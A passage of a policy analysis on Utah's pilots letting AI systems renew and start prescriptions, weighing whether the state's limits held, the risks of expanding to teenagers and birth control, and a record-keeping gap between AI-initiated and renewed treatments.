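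These lessons are about how to run a pilot and don't show that an AI can safely start treatment. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase in August. A record of renewals would reveal little about diagnosis anyway. The state moved too soon if it meant to learn from renewals before allowing first prescriptions.

The other reading is that the limit did not hold once a company asked for more. Public Citizen had warned in its May letter that such pilots could turn into autonomous decision-making with less involvement from physicians. Fadul told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza, and Nolla is exploring birth control. A mistake with some birth control pills can cause a blood clot, so adding them would increase the possible harm as well as the number of patients.

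However, the ban on new prescriptions applied to Doctronic, and it still does. Utah never promised to keep every AI out of first prescriptions, so it did not break a general rule, though people who heard "doctor, not device" could reasonably have believed that one existed. The move may not have increased the risk per case either, since a first acne cream is probably safer than some of the renewals that Utah had already allowed. Nolla also cannot add a new condition by itself, because any change to its programme needs a written amendment signed by all parties.

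The state's next decisions will be better evidence. If it publishes Nolla's results before extending the pilot to teenagers or pills, and tightens pilots that go badly, the case for planned learning will be much stronger. It has already removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. If it keeps widening permissions while the earlier pilots are still too small to judge, the limits probably reflect what companies ask for.

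The acne pilot could also weaken the renewal rule. Doctronic's AI relies on pharmacy records to confirm that a clinician prescribed the drug. If Nolla's prescriptions appear in those records under a physician's name, as Doctronic's renewals do, a renewal AI could continue a treatment that another AI had started. To prevent this, the records would have to show whether a human or an AI made the first decision.
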